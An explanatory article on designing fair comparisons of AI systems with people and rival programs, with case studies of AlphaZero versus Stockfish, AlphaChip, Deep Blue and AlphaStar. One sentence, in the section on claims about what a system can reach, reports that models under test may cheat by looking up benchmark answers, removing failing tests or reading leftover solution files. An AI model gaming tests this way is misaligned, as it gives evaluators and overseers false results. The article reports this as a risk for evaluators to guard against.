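# Matched Conditions in Comparisons of AI with People and with Other AI Systems

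## What a capability comparison claims and what has to be matched

A capability comparison measures the performance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system against that of people, or of another AI system, on the same tasks. Researchers use such comparisons to track progress, and governments use them to judge whether a system could be dangerous. The result depends on both the abilities of the two sides and the conditions they worked under, such as how long each side worked, what it could look up and how many tries it had. Matched conditions are the resources, information and rules that the designer of a comparison holds equal, or deliberately sets, for the two sides.

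The result of a comparison can depend on a single condition, such as the time limit. In an invented example, a company wants a slow program to run faster and gives the same code to an AI system and an experienced engineer. After one hour, the AI system has cut the running time by 20%, and the engineer, who spent most of the hour reading, has cut it by 5%. After forty hours, the AI system has reached 25% and the engineer 45%. The code, contestants and scoring are the same in both cases, so the winner depends only on the time limit. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, described the same pattern in actual agents in July 2026, with agents ahead of people at small budgets and behind them at large ones. It expected that to stop being true at some point.

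The AI side in this example is the system under test, which consists of the model and any software, tools, hardware and human help that count as part of the AI contestant. The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools, memory and repeated turns. The same model in two different harnesses counts as two systems under test. In a separate review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) treats even running an agent several times and keeping the best result as a choice about the system under test.

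A budget is the limit on the time, tokens, money, experiments or attempts one side can use. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and evaluators often count them to measure inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. A tight budget can hide an ability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare testing a model with a small token limit and a single attempt to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, since a model that fails may have run out of tokens.

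Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model to show its best performance, for instance by rewording the instructions or letting it reason for longer. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that too little elicitation understates what a model can do, and that tuning prompts on the same questions used for the reported results overstates it. A comparison with people also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how many people were in the group, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

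### Four claims that need different conditions

People run comparisons to support at least four different claims, and a test that suits one of them can be worthless for another.

When the claim is that one method is better than another, such as a new harness beating an old one, everything except the method should be the same. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which recommends baselines for testing AI agents in engineering work, says the agents should share the same underlying model and tools wherever possible, because a stronger model would otherwise look like a better method. It also warns against disabling ordinary conveniences in the older setup to make the new one look better. It adds that equal time does not mean equal resources, because one side may have used more workers, processor time or human attention.

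A claim that a system can reach a certain level at all does not require equal resources. The system is being compared with a fixed standard, so the designer should give it generous resources. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, distinguishes the performance of the tested procedure from the best that any workable procedure could achieve within the same limits. A test measures the first, so apart from sampling error it gives a lower bound on the second but no upper bound. The designer still has to control for cheating. NAAIMES's list of shortcuts includes models looking up benchmark answers online, removing failing tests or finding solution files left in the test environment.

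When the claim is that AI can replace people at a given cost, the comparison is mainly about money. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, noted that even a machine with "super-human performance" is an impractical replacement if deploying and maintaining it costs several times as much as hiring a person. The comparison has to include all the costs. In METR's own trials, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the spending. Which system is cheaper can also depend on the volume of work. In a hypothetical example from Emadi, one system costs 5,000 units to build and 0.04 per query, and another of equal quality costs 1,600 to build and 0.09 per query. The second system is cheaper up to 68,000 queries and more expensive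 after that.

The fourth claim is that a system gives a malicious user a new ability. Testing it requires comparing people who have the system with people who do not, and the difference between them is the uplift. Comparing the system with an expert cannot settle the claim, because a system might fall well short of an expert and still help a novice past a step that used to stop them, or it might beat the expert in an exam and add nothing to what a search engine already offers. The compute budget should match the resources of the malicious user being considered. According to McFadyen and colleagues, results at high compute are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at low compute are informative about misuse by people with fewer resources.

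### Why "fair" has no meaning until the claim is stated

Suppose the AI system in the opening example had run as a hundred copies at once, with only the best result counted. Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on the claim. If the claim is that the system can reach a 45% cut at all, the number of copies doesn't matter. If the claim is that the system could replace the engineer, the comparison is fair as long as it counts the cost of all hundred copies. If the claim is that this harness beats another one, the other harness must also have had a hundred copies. If the claim is about misuse, it depends on whether the user in question could afford that many.

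Canaan and colleagues make a similar point about games. They argue that an advantage is unfair when it should not affect the contest, which depends on what the contest is meant to measure. Giving stronger weightlifters better starting pieces in chess would be unfair, but nobody calls weightlifting unfair because it favours the strong. They add that observers apply this idea unevenly, praising a person who knows more openings or stays calm under pressure, while they may see the same advantages in a machine as cheating.

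They conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. Their argument is against inferring human-level intelligence from winning a game, and it doesn't rule out narrower claims. They acknowledge that acting very fast or taking in vast amounts of information, which seems unfair in a game, could be just what someone wants in practical use.

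Once the claim is fixed, the designer has ten conditions to settle.

| Condition | What the designer has to decide |
|---|---|
| Opponent | Which people or which rival system, and how skilled |
| Time | How long each side may work, and whether waiting and rest count |
| Computing power | How much inference compute the model may use, and what machines either side may run experiments on |
| Money | Which costs count: tokens, wages, experiments, licences, development |
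| Tools | Whether either side may search, run code or use other software, including AI help for the people |
| Information | What each side knows about the task, and whether it learns that an answer was wrong |
| Practice | How much each side has trained on similar tasks, and whether it sees worked examples |
| Interface | How each side receives the task and how it acts |
| Attempts | How many tries each side has, and who or what picks the final answer |
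| Scoring | What counts as success, who judges it, and whether a wrong answer costs more than no answer |

What has to be matched depends on the claim, except for scoring. NAAIMES holds that outputs should always be graded the same way for every contestant, whereas prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do. Both sides should also know the rules beforehand. METR observes that a contestant who expects to work for a week will choose a different strategy from one who expects to work for a day, so telling only one side its budget makes the conditions unequal.

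### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a person or system can do, from performance, what it did on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to AI, drawing on research on infants. Babies drop their toys, seemingly unconcerned about gravity, which might suggest that they don't know unsupported objects fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated, the babies stared longer at those objects, as if surprised. Poor motor control could explain the dropped toys instead.

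Firestone describes three ways to remove such obstacles from a comparison, each with a case from image recognition:

- Limit the machine like a person. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog, and many researchers took this as proof of a deep difference. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the networks. The changes that still fooled them added visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog as well.
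- Limit people like the machine. Networks confidently gave names such as "crossword puzzle" to patterns that look meaningless to people. Those networks could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- Give each side a different version of the task. People recognise an object in a cropped patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past some critical size, and then they abruptly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually. The patches, however, came from experiments on people. With patches selected for machines, Funke and colleagues found the same sudden drop in the networks.

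In the last case identical materials were what made the test uneven.

The networks in these studies are out of date, but the same problem arose with language models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) recounts a dispute over sentences with deeply nested clauses. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than models at matching subjects with verbs in such sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also count too little computation as an obstacle, because the same model can fail a problem with a short chain of reasoning and solve it with a longer one.

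This way of thinking can excuse any failure. Firestone's answer is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He still did not acquire its grammar, so pronunciation could not explain the failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single result, whether a success or a failure, does not settle whether a system has a capacity. How much this matters depends again on the claim. Someone asking whether a system can reach a dangerous level wants to know its competence, while a company about to replace its engineers should care about performance under the conditions in which the system will work.

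Nobody can observe competence directly, so evaluators have to infer it from scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators should state what they take a score to be evidence of. Most benchmarks rely, usually implicitly, on classical test theory, which writes an observed score as φ = θ + ε, where θ is the true score and ε is random error that averages out to zero. Capability then means the average share of right answers. Item response theory, which underlies many modern school tests, instead estimates a hidden ability from which questions a contestant got right and how difficult they were. The two theories can give different results. In Jo and Wilson's trial with seven open models, one model had the same accuracy on two sets of questions but a higher estimated ability on the harder set.

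Their more important point for matched conditions is that theories made for people treat the error ε as noise, but in AI systems the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding text can consistently push scores in one direction. Asking more questions in the same format will not cancel that out, so an unmatched condition looks like a difference in ability. Jo and Wilson therefore propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record, among other things, which factors they held fixed and which they averaged over. They consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools and need only be quick and simple. That seems reasonable when a developer compares two versions of its own model, but much less so when the score is used to make a claim about how AI compares with people.

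### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The number of attempts can reverse a result by itself. Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails one try with probability 1 − p and fails all of k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance of ten failures is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A rival that succeeds half the time but gets only one try scores lower, at 50%. With ten tries, the rival would score 99.9%.

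The formula applies to one problem at a time, so an evaluator who wants a benchmark's ten-try score has to run the ten tries rather than calculate it from the average. For example, a system that averages 10% may always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case its score would still be 10% after ten tries.

A right answer among ten is also of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is. If the system in the example picks one of its ten answers at random, its chance of being right is 10%, the same as with a single try. Emadi calls the chance that the set contains a right answer coverage, and the chance that the returned answer is right returned-answer accuracy. Returned-answer accuracy equals coverage multiplied by the chance that the selector picks a right answer when there is one. In his worked example, each try succeeds with probability 0.2 and the budget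 is 12 units. A selector that uses little of the budget leaves room for ten tries. Coverage is then 89%, but the selector picks correctly only 65% of the time, so the user gets a right answer 58% of the time. A better selector that uses more of the budget leaves room for six tries. Coverage falls to 74%, but the selector picks correctly 95% of the time, so the user gets a right answer 70% of the time.

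Some tasks have an automatic way to identify a correct answer. Software tests can run a program, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof. Without such a check, it is harder to benefit from more samples. Brown and colleagues, whom METR quotes, found in 2024 that majority voting and similar ways of choosing among answers stopped improving beyond several hundred samples. McFadyen and colleagues tested newer models with and without feedback on whether a submission was correct. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark in their main experiment, and the feedback mattered most on a set of expert-knowledge questions and a set of software engineering tasks.

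Whether to report the rate of at least one success in ten attempts thus depends on who will use the answers. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked can pick out the successful attempt, so the 65% may be the right figure for a claim about misuse. But a patient who asks a chatbot about a dose gets one answer and has no way to check it.

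## Setting up a rival program: version, hardware and settings

When a new AI system is compared with a rival program, called the baseline, the new system's developer usually installs the rival, chooses its settings and finds a machine for it. The developer knows the rival much less well than the new system, so even an honest developer can end up beating a weakened opponent.

To claim that a new system beats the best existing program, its developer needs to test it against the current version of that program, with settings chosen by someone who knows the program, suitable hardware and the inputs it normally works with. For a chess program, those inputs include a library of opening moves; for a language model, the equivalent decision is which harness to use. The program's documentation is a good place to start. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, advise running it on nearly all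 of the processor's threads (streams of work handled in parallel) and giving it more memory as the number of threads and the thinking time grow.

Stockfish lost a match that led to a well-documented dispute over its version, hardware and settings. The winning program's developers later repeated the match under better conditions, so we can see what changed.

### The 2017 match

In December 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The chess program Stockfish at that time used a very fast search and judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned. It had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a contest between chess programs.

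Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish ran on 64 threads with 1 GB of hash memory, and each side had one minute a move. AlphaZero used one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. Elmo, the 2017 world champion among shogi programs, ran with the same number of threads and amount of hash memory as Stockfish and lost to AlphaZero by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

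AlphaZero was unbeaten only in games from the normal starting position. DeepMind also ran matches from popular openings, and ChessBase's *Alpha Zero comparing orang utans and apples* points out that AlphaZero lost some of these when it played Black. In one variation of the Sicilian Defence it won 3 games, lost 7 and drew 40.

Chess players measure differences in strength in Elo points. If one side scores a share S of the available points, with a draw counting as half, its lead is

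d = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S)).

AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 Elo points. A harmless-looking setting can lower a program's rating by about as much. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's own measurements, reports a loss of 97 Elo points when version 15.1 had to report its two best moves instead of one.

### What the objections were worth

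Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Doggers that the results were "not particularly meaningful" by themselves (*AlphaZero Chess*). He objected to the old version, the untested number of threads, the small hash memory and the fixed time per move. Other programmers added that Stockfish had played without an opening book or endgame tables.

Stockfish 8 was a year old. According to the project's measurements, Stockfish 9 was 40 to 50 points stronger in very fast games, but it had not yet been officially released. In *Alpha Zero*, a forum discussion that Mark Watkins started under the name BB+, the programmer H.G. Muller argued that the latest official release, which had also won the TCEC, was the logical choice. Watkins thought DeepMind should have known about the stronger development version. "Current version" can mean the latest official release or the latest development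 version, so a careful report names the exact version and its date.

The hash table is the memory in which a chess program stores positions it has already analysed. The same position often arises through different orders of moves, and a program that finds it in the table can skip the analysis. Once the table is full, the program has to overwrite old entries and analyse some positions again. Stockfish's threads also share results through this table, so a table that is too small could weaken the program more when it runs many threads.

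Watkins estimated that Stockfish would fill 1 GB of memory about a third of the way through each one-minute search. The Stockfish project now recommends 64 MB per thread for a game in which each side has about a minute in total, which comes to 4 GB for 64 threads. DeepMind provided 1 GB, a quarter of that, for games in which each move took a minute.

It is less clear how many points Stockfish lost because of this. Muller estimated that each doubling of the memory added only 5 to 8 points, while Mark Lefler, who helped to write the rival program Komodo, guessed a total loss of about 50. In *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, Kai Laskos played 1,000 games between two copies of Stockfish that searched to the same depth. The copy with 128 MB won 117 games and lost 84 against the copy with 1 MB, and it needed about 20% less time. In the Stockfish project's later tests with version 15.1, cutting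 the table from 256 MB to 16 MB left it 77% full on average and weakened the program by about 21 points. Cutting it to 1 MB weakened the program by 95. A loss of some tens of points in the 2017 match is therefore plausible, although none of these tests used 64 threads and a minute a move.

Romstad's worry about the threads was probably less serious. The project later found that in short games, 64 threads still did about half as much useful work per position searched as a single thread, and that proportion rose in longer games.

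The fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from managing its own time. In most tournaments each player has a set amount of time for the whole game and decides how to divide it among the moves. Romstad said the developers had put a lot of effort into making Stockfish recognise critical moments and spend longer on them, and this work was useless with exactly one minute for every move.

An opening book is a stored collection of good first moves. Lefler said that entering the World Computer Chess Championship without one "would be suicide", and he argued that AlphaZero had in effect learned its own book during training. Muller countered that AlphaZero had learned to play chess well and was working out its opening moves during the game, as Stockfish could. Their underlying disagreement was about what the match was for. A test of search and judgement can reasonably leave out the book, but anyone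 claiming to have beaten the best chess program should have let it use everything it takes to a tournament.

Endgame tables list the perfect result for every position with only a few pieces left. The project found that Stockfish 8 gained about 16 points in fast games from tables for up to six pieces. Version 17.1 gained nothing, within the margin of error, so advice about settings can go out of date as the program changes.

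Lefler added 40 points for the version, 50 for the memory and some for the book, and concluded that together they could explain the whole gap. That sum is unreliable because gains measured separately need not add up, and most of these figures come from fast games between copies or versions of Stockfish. Gains can also shrink when the games are longer and more of them end in draws. From one set of balanced openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 108 points in very fast games and by 72 when both sides had six times as long. The sum was a good reason to doubt the size of AlphaZero's lead, but only another match could show whether the lead would disappear.

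### The 2018 rematch

In December 2018, *Science* published DeepMind's results from a new match between Stockfish and an updated AlphaZero. The match, described by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, used the time limits of the 2016 TCEC final. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the rest of Stockfish's configuration, which also followed that final.

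| Condition | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish version | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 8; a newer version in a separate match |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables | None reported | Up to six pieces |
| Opening book | None | None in the main match; tested separately |
| Time for each side | One minute a move | Three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
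| AlphaZero's hardware | Four TPUs | Four TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

AlphaZero won again, but by a smaller margin. McGourty's *AlphaZero really is that good* (2018) gives the score as 574.5 to 425.5, a lead of about 52 points by the formula above, which is half the earlier figure. ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018) described the result as roughly the same as before and put the lead at 104 points, which does not fit that score. Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. No one can say how much of the change came from Stockfish's better settings, because the games were also longer and AlphaZero itself had changed.

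DeepMind ran further matches to answer particular objections. AlphaZero beat the newest development version of Stockfish, dated 13 January 2018, and Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that the results were almost identical to those against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero also beat a variant of Stockfish with a strong opening book, though the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White. Some of AlphaZero's losses may instead have come from choosing its opening moves partly at random, which it had to do in this match to avoid repeating the same games. Silver and colleagues say that this led to more defeats.

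In the time-handicap matches, Stockfish kept its full three hours. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of that time but lost with a thirtieth.

AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo. It also won at the faster time limits of the 2017 shogi championship and against a second strong program. It won 46% of the games even with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

These matches answered the objections about the old version, the memory, the threads, the fixed time and the endgame tables. They also showed that the lack of an opening book had not decided the result. AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of January 2018 on the machines DeepMind used. The matches are weak evidence about today's chess programs. Stockfish adopted a small neural network of its own in 2020, and by version 15 it was roughly 470 to 560 points stronger than version 8 in fast games, depending on the openings.

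### Can different kinds of processor be made equal?

The objection to the hardware was harder to answer. José Camacho-Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master quoted in The Register's *Checkmate*, pointed out that programs in the TCEC all play on the same processor. That rule works when all the programs use the same kind of chip, but Stockfish cannot run on a TPU, and AlphaZero would be far slower on an ordinary processor. DeepMind instead ran each program on the kind of hardware it was designed for, which raises the question of how much of one kind is equal to a given amount of the other.

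In the forum discussion, the size of AlphaZero's hardware advantage depended on how it was measured. Watkins first counted operations. He put the four TPUs at 50 to 100 trillion a second and Stockfish's machine at no more than 1 trillion, which gave AlphaZero an advantage of around a hundred to one. Muller replied that a TPU is a single chip with about the same number of transistors and power consumption as other advanced chips, but uses more of those transistors for multiplication. Watkins accepted that power was probably the better measure. At 75 watts each, the four TPUs would draw 300 watts, which he guessed was similar to Stockfish's machine.

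Both can be right, because two machines that use the same amount of power can perform very different numbers of operations. According to a Google paper that Watkins quotes, the TPU performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as other processors of its time. The operations also aren't interchangeable, since Stockfish can't use a TPU's multiplications.

Price matters most to a buyer, but it was hard to establish here because, as Romstad noted, TPUs were not for sale. DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, a summary of the 2018 results, likens the speed of one TPU to that of a Titan V graphics card but warns that the designs are "not directly comparable". ChessBase added that a $1,200 card performed nearly as well as a Titan V. Four such cards would cost $4,800, far less than a supercomputer. ChessBase did not price Stockfish's two 22-core server processors, so these figures don't show that the two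 sides cost the same.

The number of positions a program examines per second is a poor measure of its hardware. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 a second against Stockfish's 60 million, which would suggest that AlphaZero was at a disadvantage. But AlphaZero does much more work on each position, and choosing which positions to examine is part of a program's skill.

The time-handicap matches offer a way around the problem, because giving AlphaZero a tenth of the time is roughly like running it on a machine ten times slower. AlphaZero lost its lead somewhere between a tenfold and a thirtyfold handicap, which shows how large the hardware advantage would have to be to change the winner. The matches don't establish how to measure that advantage. Someone who thinks power is the right measure can conclude that AlphaZero would have won comfortably on equal terms, while someone who counts operations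 and accepts Watkins's hundred to one should conclude that it would have lost.

The Stockfish project compares its own versions similarly, by measuring how much extra time the older one needs to play as well as the newer one. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 in very fast games and about sixteen times as long in slower ones. A handicap measured at one time limit may therefore not hold at another.

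Critics also confused the hardware used for playing with the hardware used for training. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero was "basically using the Google super computer". AlphaZero played on four TPUs, but DeepMind had used 5,000 to generate practice games during training. The training hardware doesn't affect the claim that the finished program played better chess, but it does affect the claim that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of learning, which Romstad called highly misleading. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one chip.

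### When the new method is the one set up badly

In the chess dispute, critics said the developers of the new program had weakened the old one. In a dispute over chip design, the developers of a new method said their critics had weakened that method.

Chip designers decide where to put a computer chip's large blocks, such as memory units. Google researchers trained a program to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a score. They presented the method in 2020, published it in *Nature* in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip.

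*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares Google's method with three baselines. The human baseline came from a professional design team that had refined its layouts over several weeks with feedback from commercial software. RePlAce, an existing placement program, had the same general goal but optimised a different formula, so the choice of score could favour one side. Simulated annealing, an older technique, makes random changes, keeps those that help and accepts some that hurt, though fewer as it goes on. The Google team gave it the same inputs and formula as their own method. That helps, but the strength of an annealing program also depends on how well it is tuned and how much computing power it has.

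Outside researchers led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng tried to reproduce Google's work and presented a critical assessment at a chip-design conference in 2023. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design software, reviewed the outside evidence and argued that Google's method did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial tools.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the 2023 assessment had not run their method as *Nature* described it. They made four complaints:

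- The critics had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chip designs before it sees the new one.
- They had used a twentieth of the programs that collect experience for training, and half as many graphics processors.
- They had stopped training before the results levelled off.
- Their test chips were not representative of modern ones.

If these complaints are accurate, the assessment cannot show how well the full method works. Pre-training is how the method learns from experience, and leaving it out is more drastic than giving Stockfish too little memory. Using fewer machines might have mattered less if training had run longer, but Goldie and colleagues say the critics also stopped it early.

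The assessment could still show, more narrowly, how well the method works for someone who starts from scratch with modest hardware. If pre-training counts as part of the method, the comparison should also include the resources it uses. Simulated annealing needs no pre-training on earlier chips, so a company with few designs of its own might reasonably prefer it even if AlphaChip produced somewhat better layouts.

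The critics, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), revised *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* after Google released a new version of AlphaChip. They tested that version both from scratch and with fine-tuning, and studied Google's newly published guidance on pre-training. They added test chips in more modern technology and used a commercial tool to measure the power, speed and area of the finished layouts. They also improved simulated annealing's search strategy and ran it on several threads. In their view, nobody outside Google has yet confirmed that the pre-training method works as described or that the approach scales to larger designs.

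Goldie and colleagues point to AlphaChip's use in advanced chips across Alphabet and by outside chipmakers. This use is good evidence that the method is useful in practice. It doesn't show whether AlphaChip beats a well-tuned annealing program given the same computing power, because a company can adopt a tool without running that comparison.

### Who should choose the settings

Researchers can avoid the suspicion of bias by copying settings from a competition, as DeepMind did in 2018. No such neutral choice existed for the opening book. Matthew Lai of DeepMind, quoted in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019), said critics would have found a bad line in any book and accused the team of choosing it on purpose. The team settled on a book that Stockfish had generated.

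An open competition goes further, because each team sets up its own program, which removes arguments about settings. Muller hoped to see AlphaZero in the World Computer Chess Championship. Lc0, an open-source attempt to reproduce AlphaZero's success, was competing against Stockfish in public by the end of 2018. The organisers still have to decide on the hardware and the time limits, so people can still argue about processors.

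Publishing the code lets other people repeat the comparison. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code, so nobody outside the company could rerun the match with different settings. Lai, in *Alphazero news* (2018), explained that the program was closely tied to Google's internal systems and that the published algorithms were enough for others to rebuild it. Google did publish code for its chip-placement method, but the dispute continued because outsiders also needed the right pre-training and enough computing power.

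An easier precaution is to send the planned settings to the rival program's developers before the experiment. Romstad listed the problems with Stockfish's configuration within a few days of the preprint's release, and he could have done so before the match.

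## Matching senses, speed and preparation in games against people

AlphaZero and Stockfish both received chess positions as data and returned moves, so disputes over their match concerned software and hardware. A person who plays against a program also has to watch a board or screen, move a hand, stay calm and make sense of an unfamiliar opponent. Canaan and colleagues sort the differences between human players and programs into seven dimensions.

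| Dimension | How a person and a program can differ |
|---|---|
| Input | A person looks at a screen, while a program may receive the state of the game as a list of numbers |
| Output | A person needs time to react and can miss with the mouse, while a program may send exact commands |
| Experience | A program can practise on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime |
| Knowledge | A program may have stored openings and endgames, or information about its opponent |
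| Computation | A program can play out possible moves in advance, while a person may not use even a spare board |
| Psychology | Only the person gets tired or anxious |
| Common sense | A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in a new game can guess which one to collect |

It is hard to say how far a designer should go in evening out these differences. Canaan and colleagues take two positions to their extremes. If any outside aid counts as part of a player's mind, a person could let a program choose every move and the match would still count as human against AI. But no program could win fairly if every technique that people lack were unfair.

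Justesen, Debus and Risi avoid this problem in *When Are We Done with Games?* (2019). They treat each player as a black box and compare only perception and movement, so a judge does not have to decide whether a stored opening is knowledge or cheating. But their test ignores preparation and stamina, which were the main issues in the most famous dispute of this kind.

### Deep Blue and the right to prepare

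In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. A year earlier Kasparov had beaten a previous version 4–2. Manual speed and eyesight matter little in chess at tournament speed, so the match easily passes the black-box test.

Kasparov's games were public, and Deep Blue's team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from him. He said that he should have been able to see Deep Blue's previous games too, and that the match should have been longer because he needed time to rest. Deep Blue's developers later wrote that none of the preparation aimed at Kasparov came up in the 1997 games. A prepared trap therefore probably didn't decide the match, but Kasparov still knew far less about Deep Blue than its programmers knew about him.

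The rules also let IBM's team change the program between games. Human players adjust their plans overnight too, often with help from assistants, so this was not obviously unfair. But it meant that the match tested the machine together with its programmers, and that Kasparov could not rely on what he had learned about the program the day before.

After losing the second game, Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine during play and asked for the logs of its calculations. IBM refused at the time but published them later. No evidence of human help has emerged. An organiser could have avoided the dispute by having a neutral official collect the logs after each game.

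Six games were also too few to show who was stronger. If two equally strong players draw half their games and each win a quarter, a six-game match has about a 23% chance of ending level, and each player has a 39% chance of winning it. A one-point victory is therefore weak evidence of greater strength, and fatigue or nerves could have made the difference. Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves and said he had lost his fighting spirit.

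Later programs made the question irrelevant for chess. By 2019, according to Canaan and colleagues, the best programs were rated about 3,500 and the best people about 2,800. At that gap, a person would score less than 2% of the points, and rest or preparation could not plausibly make up the difference.

### AlphaStar and the misleading average

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and fight. Each player commands one of three races: Protoss, Terran or Zerg. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch (known as TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (known as MaNa), and won all ten.

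DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of these results, states that the MaNa match took place "under professional match conditions". But several conditions favoured the program. It had trained only for games between two Protoss players on a single map, and TLO normally played Zerg. It also received a list of units directly from the game. It could see only the areas visible to its own units, but it saw them all at once, whereas people have to move a camera around the map.

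The most heated argument was about speed. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map.

A whole-game average cannot support that conclusion, because speed matters much more at some moments than at others. Suppose a program makes 150 actions a minute for nine and a half minutes, then 1,000 a minute in a decisive thirty-second battle. It averages about 193 actions a minute. A person who makes 270 a minute throughout has a higher average, although the program was almost four times as fast in the battle. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 50 actions in any five seconds, but the program could use all 50 within one second.

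Human averages also include many actions that achieve nothing. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reviewed recordings of the games for the research group AI Impacts. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, the fastest five seconds came to 615 actions a minute for MaNa and 495 for AlphaStar. MaNa reached his peak early on by switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving either any orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, where most of its actions needed precise timing. When Korzekwa added pointless key presses to his own play, his average rose from 50 to 130 actions a minute, and he played about as well as before.

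Korzekwa then looked at combat separately in 15 games between professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he could not confirm that anyone had exceeded about 450 with useful combat actions alone. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. These figures are rough, because Korzekwa decided by eye which moments counted as combat and says he is no expert on the game, but the gap is wide enough that speed probably had a substantial effect on the result. Five days after its announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

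MaNa won an exhibition game in January 2019 against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. This version had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December, so its loss doesn't show that the earlier agents won because they could view the whole map at once. DeepMind trained a camera version and a whole-map version for equal periods and found them almost equally strong, but it measured this against other AlphaStar agents. Korzekwa thinks that the camera and the short training both contributed to the loss. He also considers a third explanation, that AlphaStar had always had obvious flaws and MaNa needed six games to find one.

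DeepMind tightened the conditions for the version it described in *Nature* in October 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested it on StarCraft II's public online service and reported the results in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

| Condition | December 2018 | Online games, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map | Camera |
| Most actions in five seconds | 50 | 22 |
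| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Volunteers, who did not know which opponent was AlphaStar |
| Result | Ten wins, no losses | Ranked above 99.8% of players |

The limit of 22 actions was stricter than it looks, because moving the camera counted as an action, according to *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's October 2019 post about the new version.

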